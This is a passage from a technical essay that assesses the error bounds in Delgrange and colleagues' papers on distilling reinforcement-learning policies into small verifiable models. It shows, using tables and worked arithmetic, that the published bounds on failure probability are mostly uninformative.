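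average |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ),

where V is the discounted failure probability in the real environment and V̄ is the same quantity in the model. The label-based bisimulation distance has the same bound. When rewards count as well, the reward loss adds to it.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate both losses from a run. At each step they look up the probability p the model assigned to the state that came next, and they average 1 − p. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps are enough to get both estimates within ε of their true averages with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, they need 33,424 steps.

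However, when γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the bound. Estimating the bound to within 0.01 takes about 330 million steps. The stated confidence holds only if the samples come from separate runs or from moments far apart, because consecutive steps of one run are not independent.

The estimate is too high for a random environment. If the next state depends on a fair coin and the model is perfect, p is always 0.5 and the estimated loss is 0.5, although the true loss is zero. In a deterministic environment, the estimate is not inflated in this way, and the loss comes from the coarseness of the model. Suppose a slow car stays in the same cell of the model for nine steps and moves on at the tenth. The car's motion involves no chance, but the model records only the cell, so it has to use probabilities of 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for moving, and its loss is 0.9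 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

### Five control problems

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez tested the method on standard simulated control problems, including a pole on a moving cart and a lunar lander. The models encoded each state in 9 to 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 states, and the simplified policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. Training was delicate because the encoder tended to give every state the same code, which makes the next code perfectly predictable but the model useless. Preventing this required a carefully timed schedule.

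The transition loss mostly ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper presents these values as upper bounds on the average bisimulation distance, but its inequality multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) changed the training objective to include the losses more directly. The codes no longer collapsed, and distillation was up to ten times faster. They then computed the discounted probability of failure in each model with γ = 0.99. The last column below shows the transition loss multiplied by 99.

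| Problem | Failure | Model states | Transition loss | Failure value in the model | Bound on its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Unsafe position or angle | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Car in a valley | Never reaches its goal | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Two-link arm | Never reaches its goal | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | No safe landing | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
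| Pendulum | Ends outside the safe region | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds is informative. The car's failure value of zero therefore describes only the model. Even for the lander, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is below 0.884, a horizon of about nine steps. With γ = 0.99, the lander's loss would have to be 1,300 times smaller to bound the error by 0.01.

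The models are probably much more accurate than the bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward in each model with the average from simulated runs, and found differences between 0.04 and 4.3. With rewards scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as the theory assumes, the discounted total could be anywhere from −50 to 50. These small differences are good evidence for the models, but they concern rewards rather than failures and don't prove anything about safety.

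The failure values need careful interpretation because discounting gives late failures less weight. A lander that has not landed safely fails only when its attempt ends. If every attempt lasted 200 steps, a lander that always failed would score 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, and a score of 0.070 would mean that about half of all attempts fail.

As with imitation error, counting failures directly gives a stronger guarantee. At 200 steps per attempt, 33,424 steps make 167 attempts. If none of them fails, the failure rate is below about 3 per cent with 99.5 per cent confidence. This bound requires neither discounting nor a model. A model may be more valuable for finding problems than for certifying that there are none. Engineers can use it to investigate new questions without running the machine again, and to look for the states from which failure is most likely.

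### Rare states and other starting points

A bound on an average is least informative about rare, dangerous events, which matter most for safety. Suppose a violent gust has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the pole at each step, and the real pole always falls while the pole in the model always recovers. This error adds only 0.0001 to the transition loss and about 0.01 to the bound. The bound is correct, because the discounted failure probability at γ = 0.99 is about 0.01, but the probability that the real pole falls within 10,000 steps is 0.63.

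Choosing the model with the smallest estimated loss can make this worse. For the machine that fails with probability 0.001 per step, a model with the correct failure probability has an estimated loss of about 0.002. A model in which the machine never fails has an estimated loss of 0.001, so the false model scores better. Delgrange and colleagues chose among their trained models by weighing the losses against the reward earned, and neither measure gives much weight to a rare failure.

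The papers also bound the difference in value between two individual real states, s and t, that have the same code. The difference is at most γL_P/(1 − γ) times (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)), where ξ is the fraction of time the system spends in each state. If each state occurs once in 10,000 steps, the second factor is 20,000. Most individual states of a continuous system have probability zero, so the formula gives no bound for them.

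Users usually care most about the error at the state where a run begins. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) bounds this error by L_P/(1 − γ) times the average length of a run. The bound grows with run length because only one of a run's n steps is at its start, so the error at that step can be n times the average over all steps.

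The paper uses the learned models to plan a route through a grid of rooms with moving adversaries. It trains one policy for each of four exits, and a planner chooses among them using the success probabilities in the models. The four transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78. With nine rooms and three lives, the controller reached its goal in 70 per cent of test runs, while an ordinary learned policy struggled to learn the task. But the model greatly overestimated the discounted success value, predicting 0.434 when the tests gave 0.010. The paper nevertheless describes the observed values as close to the predicted ones.

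That work also shows how much the losses depend on where runs start. In training, the agent enters each room at a random entry point. Under the planner, it enters wherever the previous room's policy takes it, and the states it visits may be quite different. Delgrange and colleagues point out that in the worst case the old and new losses are unrelated. Their theorem connects the two through a factor κ, which is the largest ratio between the old and new starting probabilities raised to the power of the number of states in a room. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, κ is about 13,800. A manufacturer would do better to measure the losses again in the conditions where the controller will work.

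These guarantees apply only to the simplified policy. There is no bound on how far the original network departs from it, even if the two earn the same reward, so the manufacturer has to install the simplified policy and its encoder instead. This may be an advantage, because the simplified policy acts the same way in all states with the same code, and Delgrange and colleagues report that distillation can remove some of the original's oversensitivity. They also found that policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work to distil.

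*Deep SPI* (2025), a later method, skips distillation and adds the transition and reward losses to the training objective. It also keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Under the theory's assumptions, these two changes guarantee that the expected reward never falls from one update to the next. On Atari games, Deep SPI matched and often beat PPO, a standard training algorithm. The guarantee is about reward, and the paper leaves using its learned models for formal safety methods to future work.
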